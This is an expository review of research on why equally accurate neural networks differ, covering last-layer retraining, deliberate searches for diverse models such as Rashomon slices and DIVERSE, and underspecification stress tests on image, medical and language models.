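Other assessments of linear heads are mixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) says earlier work found limited improvements from last-layer ensembles, while LoRA ensembles did about as well as ensembles of full models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also uses a shared model with separate linear heads, and Zhang and colleagues report that this performed about as well as a full ensemble. The *Scalable Ensembling* paper cites Gleave and Irving's finding that such heads can make a reward model much better calibrated, although this was only weakly related to performance on summaries.

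None of this directly tests what frozen features allow, because in both linear-head designs the shared language model is trained along with the heads. Averaging can also improve answers without much diversity, by cancelling small random errors.

### Retraining the last layer on other data

The methods so far fit the last layer to the same data as the rest of the network, or stay close to that fit. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) instead retrains the last layer on different data, and its results are the best evidence that last-layer changes can be more than superficial.

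One of Kirichenko and colleagues' datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can do well by using the background, but it then fails on birds in the wrong setting. They trained a network as usual, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. They did the same for three other datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after, both for the worst group and on average. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

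| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The gains for the worst groups are large and come from features the network already had, which weakens Feng and colleagues' claim that changing the linear layer gives little insight into other lines of reasoning. However, average accuracy fell by about four to five percentage points on three of the tasks. With a tolerance of three points, only the new MNLI model would belong to the Rashomon set defined by ordinary test accuracy. The other three models rely on different features but are not accurate enough to count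 as equally good.

Smaller changes could stay within a tolerance. The loss is convex in the last-layer weights, so moving a third of the way from the old weights to the new ones adds at most a third of the extra loss. Some last layers should therefore rely somewhat less on the misleading feature and still remain in the set, though Kirichenko and colleagues didn't look for them.

Retraining the last layer can succeed only if the features contain the alternative in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, as they do on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird, it got only 38.4% right in the worst group. With the same birds on a plain grey background, it got 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. But these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned about birds there.

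A second experiment trained networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture at the bottom. There were three versions of the bottom picture: one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. A new linear classifier trained on their features could still identify the bottom picture accurately when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks. When the top half was misleading in just 1% of the training images, the bottom picture could be identified from the features in all three versions.

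The failure with cars and trucks suggests a limit on the search for alternatives. When two features always occur together, like the striped wings and hooked beaks in the earlier example, a network may learn the easier one and represent the other so poorly that changing only the last layer cannot make the network use it.

Even when the alternative is present, retraining the last layer may recover only part of it. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, for example calling a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When texture and shape conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 went by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%, so retraining the last layer achieved about a fifth of that increase.

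Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the groups in the new data aren't perfectly balanced. They found no improvement when the new data had the same mix of groups as the original training set, and large gains when the mix was better balanced. Refitting the last layer on more of the same data therefore won't reveal the alternative. Someone has to supply data that separate the features, or at least give more weight to examples that do.

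Hill and colleagues also checked for neural collapse, in which training drives all examples of a class towards the same features. Complete collapse would leave the last layer with nothing to reweight. On their four benchmarks, it didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training.

Last-layer retraining gave less favourable results on medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to misleading features. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that the network has stopped using those features.

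## How do the cheap methods compare with a deliberate search for different models?

Seeds, dropout and ordinary last-layer changes produce variety only as a by-product, because nothing in these procedures rewards a new model for differing from the earlier ones. A deliberate search adds that reward to the objective. If it finds equally accurate models that differ much more, the other methods must have missed alternatives that the data allow. Two searches from 2026 lead to very different conclusions about retraining.

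### Ten models trained to differ

Feng and colleagues start from a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes a photograph as a sequence of small patches. They freeze its weights and train ten concept bottleneck models on it at the same time. Each model has its own linear units for predicting the concepts, its own linear last layer for predicting the label from the concepts, and its own LoRA modules inside the frozen network. Where the frozen network has a table of weights $W$, model $m$ uses

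$$W + U_m V_m$$

and trains only the two thin tables $U_m$ and $V_m$. If $W$ has 384 rows and 384 columns, it contains 147,456 weights. With $U_m$ eight columns wide and $V_m$ eight rows high, the model trains 6,144 numbers instead. These modules sit in every attention block of the network (the parts that combine information from different patches), so the ten models can compute different features.

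Training minimises one objective for all $M$ models together:

$$\max_m \mathcal{L}_Y(f_m(g_m(x)), y) + \lambda \max_m \mathcal{L}_C(g_m(x), c) - \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(g_m)$$

Here $g_m$ turns an image $x$ into concept predictions and $f_m$ turns those into a label, while $y$ and $c$ are the correct label and concepts. The first term is the highest label loss among the models, and the second is the highest concept loss, weighted by λ. Because each term uses the maximum rather than the average, training targets the worst model, and low losses in the other models can't offset its high loss.

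The last term rewards difference. For each model,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(g_m) = 1 - \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m' \ne m} \mathrm{sim}(g_m(x), g_{m'}(x))$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two models' concept predictions for the same image. If all ten models make identical predictions, the reward is zero. If their average similarity is 0.2 and α is 0.5, it lowers the objective by 0.4. Values of α around 0.5 worked well in most of the tests, and the final method adjusts α during training.

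Error rates change in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow, so training uses smooth losses instead. Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set still depends on its actual error rates on validation data, with a tolerance of 0.03 for labels and concepts together. Feng and colleagues call the resulting small, varied collection of models a Rashomon slice.

### Concepts covered by each method

The main comparison on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with human-labelled concepts, uses concept coverage, the number of concepts that appear in at least one model's top ten. The slice covered 59, networks with different seeds 43, an ensemble with separate output heads 33 and dropout 19. An earlier version of the paper, which reports results for more datasets and for a convolutional network (ResNet-18), has the same ranking of seeds, heads and dropout:

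| Dataset and network | Slice | Random seeds | Separate heads | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, vision transformer | 59 | 43 | 33 | 19 |
| AwA2, ResNet-18 | 58 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| CUB (birds), vision transformer | 66 | 51 | 23 | 16 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 59 | 50 | 21 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 54 | 30 | 21 | 15 |

(Only the first row comes from the final version.) CelebA, a set of face photographs, has only six concepts as used here. Every method covered all six, so the models could differ only in how they weighted them.

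Feng and colleagues also looked at classes that are easy to confuse. For bobcats and leopards, the average cosine similarity between two models' concept predictions was 0.16 in the slice, 0.85 across seeds and 0.99 across dropout masks. They made the same comparison for two blue songbirds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. They report that the slice reduced the gap in accuracy between such look-alikes.

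On some datasets, dropout produced no model within the tolerance, so there was no diversity to report. The earlier results for birds suggest why. With the vision transformer, the average dropout model had a label error of 24.2% and a concept error of 10.7%, for a total of 0.35, while the average network with a different seed had a total of 0.27. The gap of 0.08 is far more than the tolerance of 0.03. Weaker dropout would presumably have kept more models in the set, but they would have been even more alike.

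Counting concepts is only one way to compare the methods. The earlier version also gives these measures for AwA2 with ResNet-18:

| Method | Label disagreement | Concept CKA | SHAP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 9.2% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Dropout | 3.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate heads | 3.6% | same concepts | 0.98 |
| Separate networks with the diversity penalty | 7.9% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
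| Slice | 4.6% | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and fourth rows. In both, each model is a complete network with all its weights free to change. The only difference is that the networks in the fourth row trained together, with a penalty on similar concept predictions. SHAP similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.13 and coverage rose from 41 concepts to 63, while accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% to 91.0% for labels and from 96.9% to 97.6% for concepts. So the architecture and the data allowed models to use the concepts in very different ways without losing accuracy, and changing the seed didn't produce such models. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim about random seeds, and it doesn't depend on the frozen network or the small modules.

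### What the seed runs had in common

The seed runs in these experiments all started from the same pretrained weights. Such copies are usually more alike than networks trained from scratch, so a similarity of 0.85 is little evidence of how similar fully retrained networks would be. Feng and colleagues' analysis of the weights is consistent with this. They compared the main directions of the weight tables in each attention block. On AwA2, networks with different seeds remained highly similar in most blocks, with a small drop in the deepest ones. In the slice, similarity fell more clearly with depth.

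Concept bottleneck models have a second source of similarity. Every network is trained on the same labels for the concepts in each image, which pushes them all towards the same concept predictions. An ordinary classifier has no such labels for its internal features. Two networks trained from different seeds could therefore be more alike at the concept stage than two ordinary networks would be at the corresponding stage. This makes the experiment a hard test of whether changing the seed produces different models, and its numbers don't transfer directly to networks trained without concept labels.

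Even so, the seed runs were far from identical. They covered 43 of the slice's 59 concepts on AwA2 and 51 of 66 on birds, so retraining would have produced some alternative explanations. The runs can have high SHAP similarity and still have fairly broad coverage because coverage counts every concept that at least one model ranks in its top ten, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the concepts with the largest scores.

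### Similarity the search was trained to lower

The gap between 0.16 and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards is only weak evidence for the method, because its objective directly lowers the cosine similarity between concept predictions. Cosine similarity can also fall without any change in which concepts the models predict are present in an image. A concept prediction is a score, positive if the model predicts that the concept is present and negative if not. Suppose one model gives "spots" and "claws" the scores 5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 5. Both models predict that both concepts are present, but the cosine similarity between their predictions is 0.04.

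Something like this must account for much of the difference. On AwA2, the slice built on ResNet-18 predicted 95.1% of concepts correctly, so two of its models can give different yes-or-no answers for at most about 10% of concepts on average. If all scores had the same size, the cosine similarity would therefore be at least 0.8. A similarity of 0.16 must come mainly from differences in the sizes of the scores, unless bobcats and leopards are unusual or the vision transformer is much worse at predicting concepts.

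Scores of different sizes raise a further worry, which the literature calls concept leakage. The score for "spots" might carry information about the species beyond whether the animal has spots, and the last layer could exploit it. The explanation in terms of spots would then be misleading. To test for this, Feng and colleagues computed, for each concept $i$,

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

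where $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ is the information that the predicted concept gives about the label, $I(c_i; y)$ the information that the true concept gives, and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the label. A value of zero means that the prediction reveals no more than the truth would. On AwA2, the average was 0.157 for the slice and 0.184 for models with the same kind of modules but no diversity penalty. A similar measure for leakage between pairs of concepts gave 0.038 and 0.044. The penalty apparently didn't increase leakage, though both sets of models had some.

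SHAP similarity and coverage are better evidence than cosine similarity, since the objective doesn't include them. They are also unaffected by rescaling a concept's scores, the simplest way to game cosine similarity. With a linear last layer, a concept's SHAP score depends on its weight times the distance of its predicted value from the average. Halving all of a model's scores for "spots" and doubling the weight therefore changes its cosine similarity to other models but not the SHAP score. The measures are still not independent of the objective, because the last layer trains along with the concept predictions and adapts to them. For dropout, a SHAP similarity near 1 is partly due to the setup, because the dropout layers were in the backbone and all the masked models shared one last layer.

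Feng and colleagues also ran a more direct test, changing the concept predictions and measuring the effect on the label. They took eight concepts relevant to tigers, such as "orange", "stripes" and "claws", and reversed the sign of five at a time. When the same five were reversed, some models in the slice lost no accuracy on tigers and others lost up to 99.5%. These models therefore depend on different concepts. But the test covered only the slice, so it doesn't show how much less the seed runs would have varied.

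Last-layer perturbation was not one of the baselines, so the separate heads serve as a substitute. Unlike in the ellipsoid method, the shared network and concept predictor were trained along with the heads, and a penalty pushed the heads towards different label predictions rather than different concepts. The ellipsoid method could look directly for a last layer that gives a chosen concept no weight. The heads' coverage of 33 therefore shows that last layers using identical concept predictions can rank the concepts quite differently, but it may understate how much the rankings can differ.

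### What the slice is good for, and its price

One proposed use is choosing a model whose basis for a prediction makes sense to an expert. On HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset, three models from a slice all correctly diagnosed a dermatofibroma (a harmless skin growth). One relied mainly on shape concepts, such as "round/oval shapes". Another relied on the absence of warning signs, such as "yellow necrosis". In the third, most of the detected concepts weighed against the diagnosis, and only "pinkish tone" directly supported it. A dermatologist could compare the three and discard one she finds implausible.

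A search that rewards difference will find accidental patterns as well as sensible ones, as long as they predict equally well, so someone still has to sort them. In the earlier version's tiger example, one model relied mostly on "meat", and "plankton" had a noticeable weight in several. Feng and colleagues suggest that both reflect correlations in the dataset.

The slice can also help decide when to withhold a prediction. If too few models agree on a label, the system asks an expert whether certain concepts are present and gives each model a weight proportional to

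$$\exp\left(-\mathcal{L}_C^{(S)}(g_m(x), c)\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts the expert has checked. Suppose six of ten models predict "beaver". If those six have a loss of 0.1 on the checked concepts and the other four a loss of 1.1, support for "beaver" rises from 60% to about 80%. In a test on beavers, the slice gave an answer for more images than a single model or the seed runs, needed fewer questions and was more accurate when it answered. Part of the first advantage may simply reflect that its models disagree less on labels.

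The search saves memory but probably not time. Training ten seed runs in parallel took about 37 GiB of graphics memory, compared with 2.81 GiB for the slice. Much of the saving comes from holding only one model's intermediate results at a time and recomputing them when needed. But a user short of memory could also train the seed runs one after another.

| Dataset | Seeds: passes × time per pass | Slice: passes × time per pass | Ratio of total time |
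|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 46 × 106 s | 251 × 143 s | 7.4 |
| AwA2 | 34 × 843 s | 176 × 833 s | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61 × 702 s | 290 × 954 s | 6.5 |

The last column multiplies out the figures for the first two. If the times for seeds cover all ten networks, as the memory figures suggest, the slice took five to seven times as long as the seeds. In that time, a user could train 50 or more networks from different seeds and keep the ten that differ most, which would be a stronger baseline than ten arbitrary seeds.

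The search is also limited in how different it can make the models. On birds, a strong diversity penalty lowered concept accuracy enough to risk pushing models out of the Rashomon set. When Feng and colleagues increased the slice from 10 models to 30 on CIFAR-10, the loss rose slightly and diversity visibly fell in both SHAP scores and CKA. They conclude that the extra models were becoming redundant.

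### A search for disagreement

Eerlings and colleagues search for models that give different outputs, whatever the reasons behind them. Their method, DIVERSE, leaves a trained network's weights alone and rescales and shifts the inputs to its nonlinear functions. If $h$ is the input to a unit's nonlinear function, the modified network uses

$$(1 + \tanh(z W_\gamma))\,h + \tanh(z W_\beta)$$

The tables $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ contain fixed random numbers, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Only $z$ varies, a list of 2 to 64 numbers that controls the whole network. Setting $z$ to zero restores the original network. If $zW_\gamma$ is 0.2 and $zW_\beta$ is −0.2 for some unit, an input of 2 becomes about 2.2.

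An evolution strategy looks for good values of $z$. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, and repeats. Each candidate's score is

$$F(z) = \mathrm{Div}(z)\, \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta(z)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where Div averages the label disagreement with the original network and the total variation distance from it, and Δ is the relative increase in training loss. With ε = 0.05, a candidate with a diversity of 0.08 and a 5% higher loss scores 0.049. A candidate with a diversity of 0.15 and a 10% higher loss scores only 0.020, so the search prefers the first. Afterwards, Eerlings and colleagues keep only candidates that stay within the tolerance on validation data, and they measure diversity on separate test data.

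The score depends on how far each new model is from the original network, not on how far the new models are from each other, so a hundred models that all differed from the original in the same way would each score well. The actual models did differ from each other. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05 and two numbers in $z$, no single model changed more than about 9% of the original's labels, but together the models changed nearly 20%.

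The comparison of DIVERSE with retraining and dropout used handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and CIFAR-10. Retraining produced the most diverse models by most measures, including ambiguity, discrepancy and the spread of predicted probabilities. DIVERSE beat it only in some cases, such as discrepancy on digits at generous tolerances. Dropout usually produced the least diverse models. DIVERSE beat it on every measure on CIFAR-10 and all but one on digits, but dropout was ahead in many cases on the X-rays. Eerlings and colleagues describe the diversity of their method, DIVERSE, as comparable to that of retraining, which fits these results only loosely.

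The case for DIVERSE is therefore mainly speed. These are the times for 640 candidate models:

| Dataset | Retraining | Dropout | DIVERSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 h 58 min | 2 min | 3 min |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 8 h 16 min | 6 min | 7 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 h 37 min | 7 min | 9 min |

The times for DIVERSE cover one run with settings already chosen. Eerlings and colleagues tried six lengths of $z$, ten starting points and five step sizes, and compared the best combination for each tolerance with the baselines. This gave DIVERSE an advantage over dropout, which used its original authors' settings. But the dropout models were selected for the Rashomon set using the test data itself, which may have made their results look better. It is hard to say which advantage was larger.

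The CIFAR-10 result also depends on a weak reference model, a VGG-16 network with 75% test accuracy. At that accuracy, two networks can disagree on up to half of the images, and other networks can easily match the reference. The 12 hours of retraining averaged about 71 seconds per network. Accurate networks trained for longer might disagree much less, though the three methods could still rank in the same order. The reference model for digits was much more accurate, at 98%, and retraining mostly did best there too.

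DIVERSE searches close to the original network, and it is unclear how much of the Rashomon set this covers. On CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, it found no acceptable models once $z$ had 16 or more numbers, and starting far from zero often failed as well. The search also becomes computationally demanding as $z$ grows. More fundamentally, the score doesn't measure why two models disagree, so the variants may differ only superficially and rely on the same features. Eerlings and colleagues concede that their method doesn't guarantee differences that are interpretable or causally meaningful.

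### Different labels from the same concepts

The two papers can both be right about retraining, because models can disagree on labels while relying on the same concepts. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from wings and beak and predicts species A if the total is positive. For an ambiguous photograph, the wings give 0.50 and the beak −0.48. A model with the weights (1, 1) gets 0.02 and predicts A. A model with the weights (1, 1.1) gets −0.028 and predicts B. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights is 0.999, so by that measure the models reason almost identically, but they will differ on many borderline photographs. The wings-only and beak-only networks are the opposite case, because they rely on different concepts but can agree on labels.

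In Feng and colleagues' earlier results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, networks with different seeds disagreed on 3.9% of labels and models in the slice on 2.2%, even though the seed runs were more accurate (95.9% against 94.4%) and so had less room to disagree. Yet the seed runs' SHAP explanations were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.10 in the slice. Seeds had the higher label disagreement in all six combinations of dataset and network for which the earlier version gives full figures. If the paper had ranked the methods by labels alone, as Eerlings and colleagues do, random seeds would have ranked above the deliberate search.

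This is because the objective pushes every model in the slice towards the correct label and rewards differences only in the concepts. Training networks with different seeds neither rewards nor penalises differences between them. On CIFAR-10, their disagreement rate of 3.9% is close to their error rate of 4.1%, a similarity Jiang and colleagues also found for networks trained from scratch. Their borderline decisions vary about as much as expected from separate runs, while their ranking of the concepts hardly changes.

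Neither paper shows how retraining from scratch affects the reasons behind a prediction. Feng and colleagues measured reasons, but only in networks that started from the same pretrained model. Eerlings and colleagues measured only outputs, and two of their three reference networks were also pretrained on ImageNet. The papers also differ on which layers produce the most diversity. In Feng and colleagues' networks, separate modules tended to increase differences between concept predictions most when they were in the deeper layers. In DIVERSE, changes to early and middle layers produced most of the disagreement, and changes to several late layers reduced it.

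## What is underspecification, and how do random seeds reveal it?

Feng and colleagues found models that use different concepts without losing accuracy. The training data and the accuracy test therefore did not determine which concepts a model should use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the 2022 journal version, they define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

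D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of these predictors, which is close to a Rashomon set. Research on Rashomon sets mostly compares models on ordinary data, whereas D'Amour and colleagues ask how models behave on data unlike the training data. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as the gap between what practitioners want from a model and what the pipeline enforces.

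A small example in the 2020 paper uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. If the rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.6 with $D$ = 2 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.15 with $D$ = 20. The share of the population infectious at once peaks at about 1.5% with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

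D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an epidemic and fitted the model by gradient descent. The starting value of $D$ determined which forecast they got. They simulated the data with the same model they fitted, so the forecasts' failure was not due to a wrong model.

### Mismatched data and overfitting

Models also fail when their training data differ from the data they are later used on, but this problem is separate from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, so retraining with another seed would produce another network that relies on it. Such a network will do worse on patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

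In an underspecified pipeline, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may well contain models that behave as intended, but held-out accuracy cannot distinguish them from the others. Models from the same pipeline then behave differently in new conditions, whereas under a mismatch they tend to fail in the same way. Correcting a mismatch by forcing a model to ignore the ink lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, but when the problem is underspecification, a constraint that rules out the unwanted models need not lower accuracy.

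Overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same source. An ordinary held-out test reveals it, and every model in $\mathcal{F}^*$ passes that test. D'Amour and colleagues' genetic experiment shows how far apart the two problems can be. They predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from 129 clusters of genetic variants. Variants in one cluster tend to occur together, so any of them can stand in for the rest. Each of 1,000 linear models used one variant per cluster. Standard software chose the variants for one model, and the researchers drew the others at random. (This experiment varied the choice of variants, not the seed.)

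With 82,309 people in the training set and so few features, the models could hardly overfit. They did about equally well on 9,662 other British participants, but their results varied far more on 14,898 participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results, which would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both, was 0.135. The standard choice of variants did slightly better than the random choices on the British participants, but no better on the others.

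### The stress-test method

A stress test examines behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. It can compare accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types, or use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs. It can also change one detail of an input, for example replacing "man" with "woman" in a sentence, and record how the output changes.

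D'Amour and colleagues train a pipeline several times with different seeds, confirm that the models score nearly the same on held-out data, and then run the stress tests. They compare the spread of the stress-test results with the spread on held-out data or with the gaps between different architectures. They also check whether held-out accuracy predicts the stress-test results. If it does, some of the models are better than others and don't belong in the same $\mathcal{F}^*$. Finally, they look for signs that the differences are systematic, because a small stress test will produce some spread by chance.

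### Image classifiers

For the largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies differed in their seeds and in the kind of random starting weights used for fine-tuning. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains distorted versions of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across networks in percentage points.

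| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The effect of the seed depends on the distortion. On pixelated images, the spread between ResNets was about 20 times the spread on the ordinary test, and BiT reached a similar ratio at low contrast. For changes in brightness, the ratio was only two or three. D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some tests varied "by orders of magnitude more" than on the ordinary test, but these figures support one order of magnitude at most.

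If errors on different images are independent, as in the earlier formula, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 test images. The 2.4 points for pixelated images must therefore be almost entirely real, while the 0.3 points for brightness are only slightly above this limit.

A network's ordinary accuracy predicted almost nothing about its accuracy on the distorted images. Jordan estimates that the true accuracy of ImageNet networks varies by only about 0.03 percentage points between seeds, so differences in their ordinary scores are mostly due to chance and can hardly predict anything.

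Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, against 16.0% of ordinary images. For BiT, the figures were 25.3% and 6.4%. But the networks also made far more mistakes on ObjectNet. Disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate for ResNet-50 on both sets of images, and about half for BiT, so most of the extra disagreement reflects lower accuracy. The spread in accuracy between networks is better evidence of underspecification. In a permutation test, it was larger than randomly distributed errors would produce.

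### Medical images and health records

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Performance varied more between networks on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller sample didn't easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks predicted probabilities about as reliably as each other on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

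The evidence from a similar experiment on skin conditions is weak. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied more than expected by chance within each of four skin types, and only one type reached p = 0.03. With four independent tests, a p-value that low would occur in at least one by chance about 11% of the time. They call these results exploratory.

Another pipeline used the records of 703,782 American patients to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors order extra tests for patients they are worried about, often at unusual hours, so the timing of a test can indicate risk even when its result doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs. For the stress test, they shifted the records to another time of day and removed all blood tests outside a basic panel.

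The overall scores changed only modestly. On early-morning records, five networks of one design (LSTM) scored around 35 out of 100, and the range of their scores grew from 0.2 to 0.5 points. Individual decisions differed more. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra tests, one LSTM network withdrew 1,400 warnings and another, with a different seed, withdrew 1,206, but the two networks had only 423 of these withdrawals in common.

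D'Amour and colleagues also trained a network without the time of day. It scored 36.8, slightly above the best of the 15 others, so a network could be just as accurate without the recorded time. A classifier could still recover the time of day from the network's internal features with 85% accuracy, so other parts of the records contained information about it.

### Language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each network 20 times per task. On one task, working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated an occupation with one gender and the share of women who work in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This range is slightly wider than the one earlier work had found between different types of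 model (0.31 to 0.55). On a second task, judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The most accurate models were not noticeably the most stereotyped.

The pretraining seed mattered as well. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained networks differed by 3.35 points, more than the top six models on the public leaderboard did, even though those models had different sizes, designs and training data. If two methods are each run only once, a difference between them may therefore come from the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a calculation of how often papers on medical imaging wrongly claim that one method beats another. This raises the amount of evidence needed for such a claim.

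D'Amour and colleagues also repeated McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment on sentence pairs and found that the pretraining seed affected the use of shortcuts too. Ordinary accuracy rarely predicted the results of their stress tests, though the rank correlation was about 0.4 for sentences with spelling mistakes. Results on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, so passing one doesn't mean a model will pass another.

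In 20 runs of word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers, gender associations were strong and hardly varied. But associations with race varied so much that their statistical significance often depended on the seed.

### Would more data remove the differences?

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of multiplicity by what would remove it. Statistical multiplicity comes from small or noisy samples. With $n$ examples, a standard bound on the gap between a model's measured and true loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the bound. With more data, models that looked equally good can turn out to be unequal.

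Structural multiplicity persists even with unlimited data of the same kind. It can arise because the loss function has several equally low minima or because the data lack relevant information. Procedural multiplicity comes from practitioners' choices, such as stopping training early, using an optimiser that misses the best model, or restricting the search to simple models.

In the bird example, suppose one bird in 10,000 has striped wings and a straight beak. A sample of 1,000 birds will probably contain none, so a wings-only model and a beak-only model will look equally good. A sample of 100,000 will contain about ten, enough to show which model is wrong. But if no such bird lives where the photographers work, more photographs from there won't help. Someone has to take photographs elsewhere or state which feature matters.

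Random seeds don't fit neatly into one category. Parikh lists the effects of starting weights and data order as procedural, but discusses underspecification mainly as structural. It may help to separate the set of equally good solutions, which the data and the class of models determine, from the one a training run reaches, which the seed affects. If a seed leads to a poor minimum that a better optimiser would avoid, the difference is purely procedural. Parikh concedes that it is hard to attribute multiplicity to one source without knowing what perfect optimisation would have found.

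### What seeds can and cannot prove

Parikh also writes that changing the seed often gives models with "similar underlying reasoning", citing D'Amour and colleagues. But their paper comes close to concluding the opposite, that changing only the seed can produce models that rely on different shortcuts. Feng and colleagues' measurements do support Parikh's statement, at least for networks that start from the same pretrained weights. It seems contradictory that changing the seed produces little diversity but still exposes underspecification.

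The two findings are about different things. Feng and colleagues compared how models use concepts on ordinary images and asked how much of the available variety the seeds covered. D'Amour and colleagues asked whether any important behaviour was left undetermined, and two models that behave differently are enough to prove that. Two runs can rank nearly all concepts alike and still differ on pixelated images.

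The argument is a simple inequality. Let $q(f)$ be some property of a model, such as its accuracy on pixelated images, and let $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ be models from different seeds that all belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Then

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}^*} q(f) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^*} q(f) \;\ge\; \max_i q(f_i) - \min_i q(f_i)$$

The left side is the range over all equally good models, and the right side is the range over the seeds. If two seeds give true accuracies of 15% and 25%, the full range is at least ten percentage points, but it could be 50. The inequality holds for true values of $q$, so the researcher first has to rule out that the measured difference is noise from a small stress test.

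If all seeds agree, the right side is zero and the inequality gives no information. The gender associations in word2vec may be the same across seeds because every good model of the text must have them, or because the usual training method never reaches the good models that lack them, however many seeds the researcher tries.

D'Amour and colleagues call their method a "conservative indicator" and say that it underestimates the impact of underspecification. They expect that changing the optimiser, learning rate or batch size as well as the random seed would reveal a much larger set of equally good models.

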